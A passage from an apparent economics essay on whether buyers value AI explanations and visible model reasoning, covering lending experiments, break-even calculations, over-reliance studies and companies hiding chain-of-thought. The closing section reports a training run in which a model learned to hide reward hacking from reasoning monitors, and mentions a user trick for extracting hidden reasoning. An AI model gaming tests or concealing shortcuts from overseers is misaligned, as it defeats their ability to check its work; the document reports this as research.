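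But wilful ignorance explains only part of the low demand. About 55% of participants skipped the explanation, and the bonus changed that share by only 9 or 10 percentage points. Many of those who skipped it had a fixed bonus and so had no money to lose by looking. They may have thought it wasn't worth the effort, or felt that the prediction had already told them what to do.

Chan also let other participants punish the decision-makers by reducing their earnings. They deducted an average of 13.3% from people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the rating. Punishment was cheap, at one cent per dollar deducted under the registered plan, but the result suggests that ignorance is a weaker excuse when other people know it was deliberate. In actual lending, though,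 refused applicants rarely learn whether the lender could have checked its model and chose not to.

A bank has more at stake than a participant with a $1 bonus, including its reputation and legal position, which could make it either more or less willing to seek an explanation. The experiment does show that an explanation can have negative value for the person making the decision. If a bank learns that its model penalises applicants from a minority religion, it must either spend money correcting the problem or knowingly leave it in place. A method that only accepts bids of zero or more cannot record that the bank would prefer not to have the explanation. The explanation would benefit the applicants, who are not the ones buying the model.

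### When people miss the benefit

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict between money and fairness and asked people to bid for an explanation that could help them earn more. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The borrower had been out of work for two years, and an AI had labelled the loan high risk. The explanation for sale was one line naming the main reason for that label. Chan collected the bids with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, according to the registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), which called for 1,000 participants.

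After the first bid, participants received a free private note saying that the borrower had spent those two years in an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which an employment gap usually meant that someone had lost their job, so it might have been wrong about this borrower.

The note should make people want the explanation more, because without the explanation they can't tell whether the employment gap was the main reason for the high-risk label. If it was, the AI has probably overestimated the risk. If the main reason was something else, such as the borrower's debts, the note is no reason to doubt the label.

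An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a correct prediction earns $1, the employment gap is the main reason for half of these labels, and borrowers labelled high risk normally default 70% of the time. Before the note, the participant should predict a default whatever the main reason was, so the explanation won't earn them anything. Now suppose that borrowers whose label came from a harmless gap repay 70% of the time. With the note but no explanation, the participant has only a 50% chance of being right. If they buy the explanation, they know when to ignore the AI, and their chance rises to 70%, which makes the explanation worth 20 cents.

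Chan's participants did the opposite of what this reasoning recommends, lowering their bids by 25.6% after they read the note. But bids rose by 23.7% among people whom Chan had guided through the logic with two short examples. A starting bid of 40 cents would fall to about 30 cents in the first case and rise to about 49 in the second. The percentages come from the Harvard Business School AI Institute article. Altiorem's summary of the paper, under its 2026 title, gives the same figures, and the 2026 abstract reaches the same conclusion.

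The note gave participants a reason for the gap, so they may have felt that they now understood the case and no longer needed the explanation. Economists call this a failure of contingent reasoning, because people did not work through what they would do in each situation the explanation might reveal.

Part of the change may have other causes. The note always came after the first bid, so some of the fall could reflect fading curiosity. That can't explain why bids rose in the guided group, but the guidance may have worked partly by hinting that the explanation was worth buying. To check for curiosity, Chan planned to show half of the participants any explanation they bought only after they made their final prediction, when it could no longer help them.

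### What a low price means

The three sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because people were asked to give up different things. The German and Japanese respondents gave up hypothetical money. The lemonade players paid real money, but only cents. Most of Chan's loan officers were not charged for the explanation, and gave up only their time and, in some cases, a comfortable excuse.

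Researchers also offered the explanations in different ways. Each lemonade player saw only one kind of advice, explained or unexplained, and put a price on the whole package. König and colleagues made explanation a separate feature that people could trade for a lower price, and Chan let people take the prediction without the explanation. An explanation may therefore make a product seem more valuable even if few customers would pay for it separately. An AI company may be better off including explanations in the subscription than selling them as an optional extra.

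Buyers' willingness to pay for explanations reflects the benefit they expect, and they may misjudge that benefit. Low bids therefore show roughly how much a seller can charge, but they are weaker evidence of how valuable interpretability is to buyers.

Buyers sometimes bid low because an explanation wouldn't help them, and a seller can't change that. If they have missed a real benefit, a demonstration might raise demand, as Chan's two examples did. But a company that teaches customers how to use explanations also creates customers for its competitors, so it has less reason to pay for the teaching.

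Buyers who fear what an explanation will reveal are a harder problem, because a more faithful explanation is more likely to expose a bias and could therefore make them want the product less. Altiorem's summary suggests legal requirements or access for auditors in such cases. This fear is a stronger argument for regulation than the one TUM drew from the German survey. Low demand alone doesn't justify regulation, since people decline to pay for many things that nobody thinks the law should require. Chan's experiments give two reasons to think that low demand understates the value of explanations, because buyers can overlook a benefit to themselves and can avoid information that would protect someone else.

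## When is an explanation worth more than a more accurate answer?

People bid little for explanations, and Chan found that they undervalue them even when explanations would improve their decisions. How much they lose by this depends on how much an explanation can save someone who uses it well.

For a buyer who only wants correct decisions, an explanation is often worth less than a modest improvement in accuracy. Explanations are most useful when the AI is wrong fairly often and the reader can use them to check its answers. In many experiments, explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong.

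### The break-even point

Imagine employees who make yes-or-no decisions with an AI's help and normally do what it recommends. Their employer wants to know whether they should read an explanation each time. The answer depends on five quantities:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy.
- *d* is the share of the AI's errors that readers catch because of the explanation.
- *f* is the share of its correct answers that readers wrongly overturn because of the explanation.
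- *L* is the cost of a wrong decision.
- *c* is the cost of reading the explanation.

The AI is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of cases. Readers catch a share *d* of those errors and save *L* each time, so the explanation saves (1 − *a*)*dL* per decision on average. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and readers spoil a share *f* of those, which costs *afL*. Reading costs *c* whether or not it changes anything. The explanation is therefore worth having when

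(1 − *a*)*dL* > *afL* + *c*

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a wrong decision costs $1,000. Suppose also that people who read its explanations catch 40% of its errors, overturn 2% of its correct answers, and spend $10 worth of time on each explanation. On average, an explanation saves $40 by catching errors, loses $18 by leading readers to overturn correct answers, and costs $10 to read, for a net gain of $12 per decision. Raising the AI's accuracy to 95% instead would prevent five errors per 100 decisions, for a gain of $50 per decision.

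The same explanation becomes a burden as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Saved by catching errors | Lost by overturning correct answers | Cost of reading | Net effect per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40 | $18 | $10 | +$12 |
| 95% | $20 | $19 | $10 | −$9 |
| 99% | $4 | $19.80 | $10 | −$25.80 |

At 99% accuracy, 10,000 decisions contain 100 errors. Readers catch 40 of them but also overturn 198 of the 9,900 correct answers, so they do more harm than good even without counting their time. With these numbers, the explanation isn't worth the time it takes to read above about 93% accuracy. If reading took no time, the limit would be about 95%.

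Higher stakes don't make explanations worthwhile in the 99% case. If a wrong decision cost $100,000, the loss from reading explanations would grow to $1,590 per decision, because turning a correct answer into a wrong one would also cost $100,000. High stakes favour an explanation only if readers correct more answers than they spoil, though people tend to ask for explanations when a lot is at stake.

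### What the example takes for granted

The result depends heavily on *f*, the share of correct answers that readers overturn. At 90% accuracy, the explanation's whole gain disappears if readers overturn 3.3% of correct answers instead of 2%. If they never overturned a correct answer, the explanation would be worth reading even at 99% accuracy, as long as a wrong decision cost more than $2,500.

The table also holds *d* and *f* fixed as accuracy rises. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would make the explanation worth even less. But readers might learn to overrule a very good model less often, which would lower *f*.

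The $50 gain from better accuracy doesn't include the price of the better model. A buyer who can't get a model that is right 95% of the time, or would have to pay $45 more per decision for it, is better off with the explanation's $12 gain. The explanation would match the full $50 only if readers caught 78% of the errors, with the other numbers unchanged.

Some employees won't read the explanation. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the price of an imaginary rental and then received advice to change it. Only half asked for an explanation, and participants were less likely to ask an AI adviser for one than a human adviser. If only half the employees in the worked example read the explanation, the average gain falls to $6.

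The calculation includes only the buyer's costs and assigns the same cost to both kinds of wrong decision. A lender usually loses more on a loan that goes bad than on a good borrower it turns away. The borrower may think being wrongly turned away is worse than getting a loan they can't repay.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 evaluators screen 48 real entries to a social innovation competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

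Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially when it advised them to reject an idea. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the people who worked alone, but the group that was also given reasons did no better than the group that wasn't.

The 2026 version of the paper is less favorable to explanations. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Evaluators who read the reasons turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel wanted to keep. They also made fewer useful overrides (rejections of bad advice), so the explanations lowered *d* instead of raising it as intended. However, the panel's verdict is only an expert opinion about which ideas deserved to advance, and some of the rejected ideas might have failed anyway.

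The same pattern appears in tasks with a definite right answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned above a certain amount. Some participants saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations meaningfully changed how often people were right. People with explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, even though they learned the correct answer after every decision, which is far more feedback than most employees get.

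Explanations can also raise confidence without improving answers. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

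### Over-reliance

A persuasive explanation can make people more likely to follow an AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) and still be useful on average, because it also makes them more likely to accept good advice. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, and lowered it by 4.9 points in the rest.

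Over all the cases, that is a gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9), worth $33 per decision if a mistake costs $1,000, before counting reading time. The gain comes from students accepting correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, not from catching errors. Unlike the explanation in the worked example, this kind becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more accurate. But a hospital might persuade doctors to accept good advice more cheaply by showing them the AI's track record.

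Khanna and colleagues argue for showing explanations selectively, which they estimate would be worth $2.59 billion a year in health care, compared with $1.82 billion if every recommendation had to include an explanation. In the worked example, an AI is 99% accurate overall but can flag the 5% of its answers that are least certain, which are right only 85% of the time. Explaining only the flagged answers gains $33 on each, or $1.65 averaged over all decisions, while explaining every answer loses $25.80 per decision. To be selective, the buyer needs a reliable warning about which answers are doubtful, which a fluent explanation doesn't provide.

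People may also over-rely on an AI because checking its answers takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports this view with five experiments. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they made the AI's mistake obvious, and people over-relied less when they could earn a larger bonus for a correct answer. A company therefore can't assume that staff will use explanations as carefully as it would like, because employees have to make the effort to read them, but mistakes mostly harm the company or its customers.

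### Where explanations do help

Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit when they replaced the visual puzzles with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Four groups of 20 people each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. The table shows how often people corrected the AI's wrong answers and how often they rejected its right ones.

| What people saw | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers rejected | Final accuracy |
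|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |

Seeing the AI's explanation raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points over seeing its answer alone. About 16 of those points came from people accepting more correct answers and 8 from correcting more errors. Only the group that saw the AI's explanation was more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time.

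Even these readers rejected 10.8% of correct answers, over five times the rate in the worked example. If their habits stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, they would improve on an AI that was right less than about 81% of the time and do worse than a more accurate one. The groups were small, so the 81% figure is only a rough estimate.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer, which is a good account of why results vary so much between tasks. Someone reading the reasons for an LSAT answer can look for a faulty step because the whole argument is in front of them. If an AI says that 8,633 is not a prime number because it equals 89 × 97, the reader can check the answer by multiplying. But if it says that a student will fail because they study too little, the reader can confirm that the student studies too little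 and still not know whether they will fail. The paper argues that most tasks are more like the student example than the prime number example.

Results in medicine are mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

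Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists catch errors, but some of their results don't fit that explanation. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as without it (25 to 31%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%), so the radiologists who saw the reasoning received better advice. The reasoning made no significant difference in the cases where the advice was equally good in every format, although this comparison excluded the cases where AI help mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice still favoured the reasoning.

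Whether an explanation helps also depends on the user's expertise. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a skin disease study in which clinicians were good at noticing the AI's mistakes and did best with its prediction alone. People without medical training trusted both correct and incorrect explanations.

An explanation can sometimes help non-experts even when the AI's prediction is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, some people who had first misread a radiology report switched to the correct answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider the case.

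A company can't count on its staff keeping the expertise that makes explanations useful. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) warns that junior employees may never develop the judgement to recognise a wrong answer if an AI does the work they would have learned from. In that case *d* would fall over the years, and the company might not notice until the AI handled a problem badly.

### When checking is cheap

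A buyer who can test an answer directly may not need an explanation. A perfect test, which finds every error and never rejects a correct answer, saves (1 − *a*)*L* minus its cost. In the worked example, a perfect test that cost $10 would gain $90 per decision, far more than either the explanation or the more accurate model. At 99% accuracy, a $1 test would still gain $9, although the explanation would lose money. This assumes that the buyer can find the right answer, or safely do without one, when the test rejects the AI's.

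Mathematics now comes close to this. A mathematician or an AI can write a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean. A small program then verifies that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. It rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing the prose version sounds. People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they intended, but they don't have to follow the proof to know it is correct.

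In October 2026, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced the checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Mathematicians can now be more confident in the theorem without reading more of its proof.

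Mathematicians still want to understand proofs that a computer has verified. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and the proof assistant Lean verified the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it. Their review wasn't needed to establish that the proof was correct, but understanding a proof lets mathematicians reuse its method, see which assumptions matter, and judge which problems to try next.

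The break-even condition leaves out the value of what people learn from reading an explanation. If that value is *V*, the condition becomes (1 − *a*)*dL* + *V* > *afL* + *c*. In the 99% example, *V* would have to exceed $25.80 per decision. A mathematician might get far more than that from one important proof, but a clerk who has already read hundreds of explanations of refused refunds would learn almost nothing from another.

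Mathematicians mostly want to understand the theorem rather than the AI. A clearly written proof would satisfy them even if nobody knew how the model had found it. Their demand can therefore fund better-written proofs without funding any research into the model's internal computations. The same is probably true of a doctor who wants to know which features of a scan point to cancer.

Outside mathematics, checks are usually less complete. A programmer can test code, but code that passes may still have a security flaw that nobody tested for. A lawyer can confirm that a case cited by an AI exists, but must still judge whether it supports the argument. Checks also take work to set up. According to *Innovating with Generative AI*, an AI product that gives plausible answers is quick to build, and most of the engineering goes into making it reliable in a particular field, including validating its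 output.

A partial check, such as rerunning a loan application with one detail changed, can still be better value than an explanation. Buyers who can run such checks have less reason to pay for interpretability, unless it finds errors that the checks miss.

### When the buyer can never check

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after they have used it. Car repair is an example, because a driver whose mechanic replaced a part may never find out whether the old one was faulty. Much AI advice is also a credence good. Someone who settles a legal dispute on a chatbot's advice won't find out how the case would have gone in court.

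A buyer in this position can't work out the break-even condition because they don't know *a*, *d* or *f*. They might badly want an explanation, since they have little else to go on, but they can't tell whether it helped. An explanation may also convince them without being informative. In the skin disease study, people without medical training found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

When the AI explained itself, the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study treated it as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. A buyer who made the same error about decisions worth $1,000 each would overvalue the AI by $152 per decision, many times the $12 that a useful explanation earned in the worked example. If that error affects what people pay, sellers can make more from persuasive explanations than from useful ones.

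Buyers who want explanations can still be misled by them. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% said it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Half of them trusted false diagnoses that came with the kinds of explanation the survey tested. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a larger study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The paper concludes that developers should put more effort into verification.

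Large buyers can measure some of what individuals can't. A hospital, unlike a patient with a single diagnosis, has thousands of old cases in which doctors eventually learned what was wrong. It could use those cases in a trial, show explanations to half of the doctors, and count the errors they catch and the correct answers they overturn. That would give it *d* and *f* before it paid for anything. A hospital that ran this trial would reward a seller for useful explanations rather than persuasive ones, but so far nothing in the market forces buyers to run one.

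Even large buyers can't observe some outcomes. A bank, for example, can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can change their applications and run them through the model again, but it can test only the changes it thinks of. Evidence from the model's internal computations could be most valuable here, because it could point to an influence that nobody had thought to test. But the bank would struggle to judge that evidence as well, so an inspection of a model's activations is itself a credence good. Inspectors could earn trust by first showing that they can find faults that someone else has planted in a model.

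## What happened when AI companies showed or hid their models' reasoning?

Many customers have been able to read a model's written reasoning, though few will ever pay someone to inspect its activations. Since 2024, AI companies have hidden this reasoning, shown it, and replaced it with summaries, and users could stay or leave after each change.

Developers complained loudly when Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning in 2025, and a few cancelled subscriptions or said they would switch. But the public evidence doesn't show that any company gained or lost many customers by showing or hiding reasoning. As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still hide their models' full reasoning.

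### From o1 to DeepSeek

OpenAI released preview versions of its o1 model in September 2024. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* describes outstanding results in mathematics, science and coding from a model trained to reason step by step, but users couldn't see the steps. OpenAI said it hid them after weighing user experience, competitive advantage, and its ability to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitoring works best when the model hasn't been trained to make its reasoning sound acceptable, and the company didn't want to show customers reasoning that might be unacceptable.

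In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on o1's reasoning. Such training, called distillation, can give a cheaper model some of the abilities of a more expensive one. Willison was unhappy that OpenAI hid the reasoning because he builds software on these models and wants to see how they reach their answers.

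In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and showed the model's reasoning in full. DeepSeek let anyone download the model, so it could not have kept the reasoning secret. Within days, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

In early February, OpenAI began showing a more detailed account of o3-mini's reasoning instead of only a high-level overview. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) connects the change to the release of DeepSeek's R1. According to *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (TechTalks, 2025), developers had struggled to follow the model's logic from the overviews and adjust their prompts.

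OpenAI gave a different reason for changing how it displayed o3-mini's reasoning in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*. It said users had reported that understanding the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers. OpenAI still hid the original text, which it called hard to understand. An extra step removed unsafe content, simplified complicated ideas and could translate the result into the user's language. TechRadar's reviewer much preferred the new display, while some users on X asked for the full text or accused OpenAI of copying DeepSeek.

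This episode is the best historical evidence for the market case, because OpenAI responded within weeks when a competitor showed more of its model's reasoning. But it did so by rewriting the reasoning text for readers, which took no research into how the model works.

Visible reasoning may also help sell a model to people who will rarely read the reasoning, because watching it once can impress them. Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalling that seeing the reasoning live was usually the "aha" moment when the company briefed people on o1.

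### Google replaces reasoning with summaries

Google let developers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning in AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, until May 2025, when it replaced the full text with summaries during its annual I/O conference. *Massive Regression*, a complaint by Ji_LingXuan on Google's developer forum, received 107 likes and many angry replies.

Several of the developers who wanted the full reasoning text had used it to find where the model misunderstood a request, so that they could fix the prompt instead of guessing. One pointed out that customers could no longer check how many tokens they were being billed for. Others valued the reasoning because it was blunter than the answer. For example, it might include a statement that the user was clearly wrong, followed by a plan to praise them anyway, and users who read this knew to think again.

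Google's staff conceded that the summaries lacked the depth people needed for debugging. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager, replied in *Massive Regression* that the change was "purely cosmetic" because the model still reasoned in full. He also said Google had removed the full reasoning from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Gemini, some months earlier. Summaries were therefore an improvement for API users, though a loss for AI Studio users.

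Kilpatrick did not mention distillation, but some developers suspected it was the real motive. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* also describes hidden reasoning as protection against copying. A company can have both motives, and readability is easier to defend in public.

One user reported cancelling a Gemini Advanced subscription and urged others to "vote with your dollars". Another planned to switch models for every application unless Google restored the full reasoning, and a third user now found DeepSeek R1 more valuable than Gemini. Google promised better summaries and earlier notice of future changes. Kilpatrick said only that Google could explore restoring the full reasoning in AI Studio.

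### Less to read in late 2026

Anthropic has gone further in hiding its models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its reasoning in full, and the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries of longer reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it.

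A developer who asks to see the model's reasoning gets a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. The developer still pays for every token of the hidden reasoning. If the developer instead asks the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, the model may refuse.

Anthropic recommends leaving the reasoning summary out of products that wouldn't show it to users, because the answer then starts to appear sooner. It guards the original reasoning to prevent distillation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, developers receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. A user could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic now rejects such edits unless the developer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. It applied this rule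 first to new accounts, then to all accounts for Fable 5.2.

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI says it did not intend this and disputes a news report that a new technique for improving performance may have made the model's thinking less transparent. A company can reverse a decision to hide reasoning, but it can't show customers reasoning that the model never wrote down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models' thinking to keep getting harder to monitor.

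Customers who insist on the full text of a model's reasoning can still get it from downloadable models, although *What Is Reasoning* (2026) warns that it can be long and confusing. In 2025 VentureBeat saw Google's change as a clear opportunity for such models. If many valuable customers had switched to them, we might expect the leading companies to have started showing more reasoning. Anthropic instead made its models' reasoning harder to extract.

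### Did users leave because of it?

To measure how much visible reasoning matters to customers, we would need to compare two similar groups of customers using the same model at the same price, with only one group able to read the reasoning. When ordinary events create such a comparison, economists call it a natural experiment. These product changes are weak natural experiments because many other things changed at the same time.

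| Change | What else could explain users' reactions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek shows R1's reasoning, January 2025 | The app was free, and developers paid $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1 |
| OpenAI shows more of o3-mini's reasoning, February 2025 | The model was a week old, and faster and cheaper than o1 |
| Google summarises Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, May 2025 | Google had also released a new version that month, which many users thought was worse |
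| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Users were also complaining about the model's quality, usage limits and price |

DeepSeek's success is the clearest sign that usage shifted, but its app was free and performed about as well as o1, so it could have become popular even with its reasoning hidden. R1 would also have attracted developers anyway because its price was about one twenty-seventh of o1's. The timing of OpenAI's response suggests that the company thought visible reasoning was part of R1's appeal, but it doesn't show how large a part.

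A person who cancelled Gemini that week could have been reacting to the new version of the model or to the reasoning summaries. Some people in the forum thread blamed the new version for bad answers, and others blamed the summaries. Kilpatrick said the summaries could not have affected quality, because Gemini produced them after it had finished reasoning. He also acknowledged many reports that the new version was worse at certain tasks.

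Forum complaints are also a poor guide to revenue. The people who posted had noticed the change and cared enough to write about it, so we can infer little from them about the customers who didn't. AI Studio was free to use, so Google could lose a user without losing a payment. The most recent evidence, The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), is weaker still because its purpose is to document what people dislike about AI. It collects complaints from the technology forum Hacker News, including one about thinking traces missing from a new Claude model.

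An AI company could settle the question fairly easily by showing full reasoning to a random half of its subscribers for three months and comparing renewal rates between the two halves. The result would be commercially sensitive, so a company that had run this test would have little reason to publish it.

### Who reads the reasoning?

Kilpatrick came closest to giving a usage figure when he wrote that a "very small" share of people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, or would read it. He gave no number, and he was defending a decision to hide the text. But Google can see what people click on in its own app, and his claim fits Chan's finding that more than half of the loan officers he studied skipped a free explanation.

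An example with invented numbers shows why a company might hide its model's reasoning despite complaints. Suppose a million people subscribe to an app for $20 a month, 2% of them read the reasoning, and a tenth of those readers cancel when it disappears. The company loses 2,000 subscribers and $40,000 of its $20 million in monthly revenue. Hiding the reasoning could easily be worth more than that if it delays a competitor's copy of the model by even a few weeks.

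If demand for visible reasoning can influence AI companies, it will probably come from developers rather than from the much larger number of people who use chatbots. A single developer may build a product that sends millions of requests to the model. Developers also get more from reading the reasoning, since they can use it to correct a prompt and then benefit every time the prompt runs.

Even motivated readers may learn less from a model's reasoning than they think. VentureBeat quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, as saying that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. He cynically suggests that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning because people would have noticed how incoherent it was.

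Kambhampati and his co-authors also question whether the text is a reliable guide to how the model solves a problem. In experiments they cite, models trained on correct answers paired with false reasoning became as good at solving problems as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. Training for newer models also rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps before it. A summary would be easier to read, but Kambhampati doubts that it would be a more accurate record of how the model solved the problem. He compares it to the tidy solution a teacher presents to the class after many false starts.

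Even if he is right, the reasoning text can still help the Gemini developers. If it shows that the model has misread an instruction, a developer can reword the instruction and see whether the answer improves. That test works even if the rest of the text is a poor record of the model's computation. A user who reads the reasoning only for reassurance has no such test. In a study by Khanna and colleagues, much shorter explanations led medical students to overrate an AI, and a long display of apparent effort could plausibly do the same.

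### What readable reasoning costs the developer

Developers can train a model to reason more readably, but it may perform somewhat worse. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. DeepSeek had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever scored well. The score depended on a correct answer and the right format, so training did not reward the model for sticking to one language.

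For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. It added this share to the score for accuracy:

total reward = accuracy reward + share of words in the target language

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the fraction of the reasoning written in English is added to that score. A correct answer whose reasoning is 60% English scores 1.6, and one reasoned entirely in English scores 2. A wrong answer can score at most 1, so the model still has to be right to score higher. But training also discourages mixed-language reasoning, even when it would have helped.

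DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced the model's performance but kept it because people preferred the result. So at least one company has given up a little accuracy to make reasoning more pleasant to read. But the reward measures only the language of the text, and a model can write perfect English that leaves out what mattered to its decision.

Making a model's reasoning more informative can take more computing power. OpenAI researchers called this extra computation a "monitorability tax" in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). They found that longer reasoning generally made it easier to detect what a model was doing. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall.

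The size of the tax depends on the models and the task. If the smaller model costs half as much per token but needs three times as many tokens, the same work costs 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as much. A company that spent $100,000 a month on the larger model would then pay $150,000, and its users would wait longer for answers of the same quality. Customers who barely read the reasoning are unlikely to choose this, though a developer might accept it for its own internal systems, where a hidden problem could do more damage.

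### When training targets the reasoning itself

A developer that sells visible reasoning has an incentive to make it attractive to customers, who might prefer text without confusion, rude remarks or admissions of cutting corners. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, which discouraged the model from admitting to shortcuts.

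The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. A grader that can read the reasoning will mark down an attempt that openly describes this plan. Attempts that solve the problem properly avoid the penalty, but so do attempts that take the shortcut without mentioning it, so training strengthens both.

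Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had actually grown. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Those it mentioned openly fell only from 89 to 80, so most of the drop in hacking-related words probably came from the model discussing its shortcuts more briefly.

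The run was small, and Google did not use it for any model it released. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and in that run the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This makes it much more likely that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the model stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

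A company that trained its models' reasoning to please customers would probably train away the blunt remarks that Gemini users missed. Those users found the reasoning useful because it differed from the polite answer, and training both to please the same reader would tend to remove the difference. Cheng adds that some models have a high degree of control over what they write in their reasoning. He reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet.

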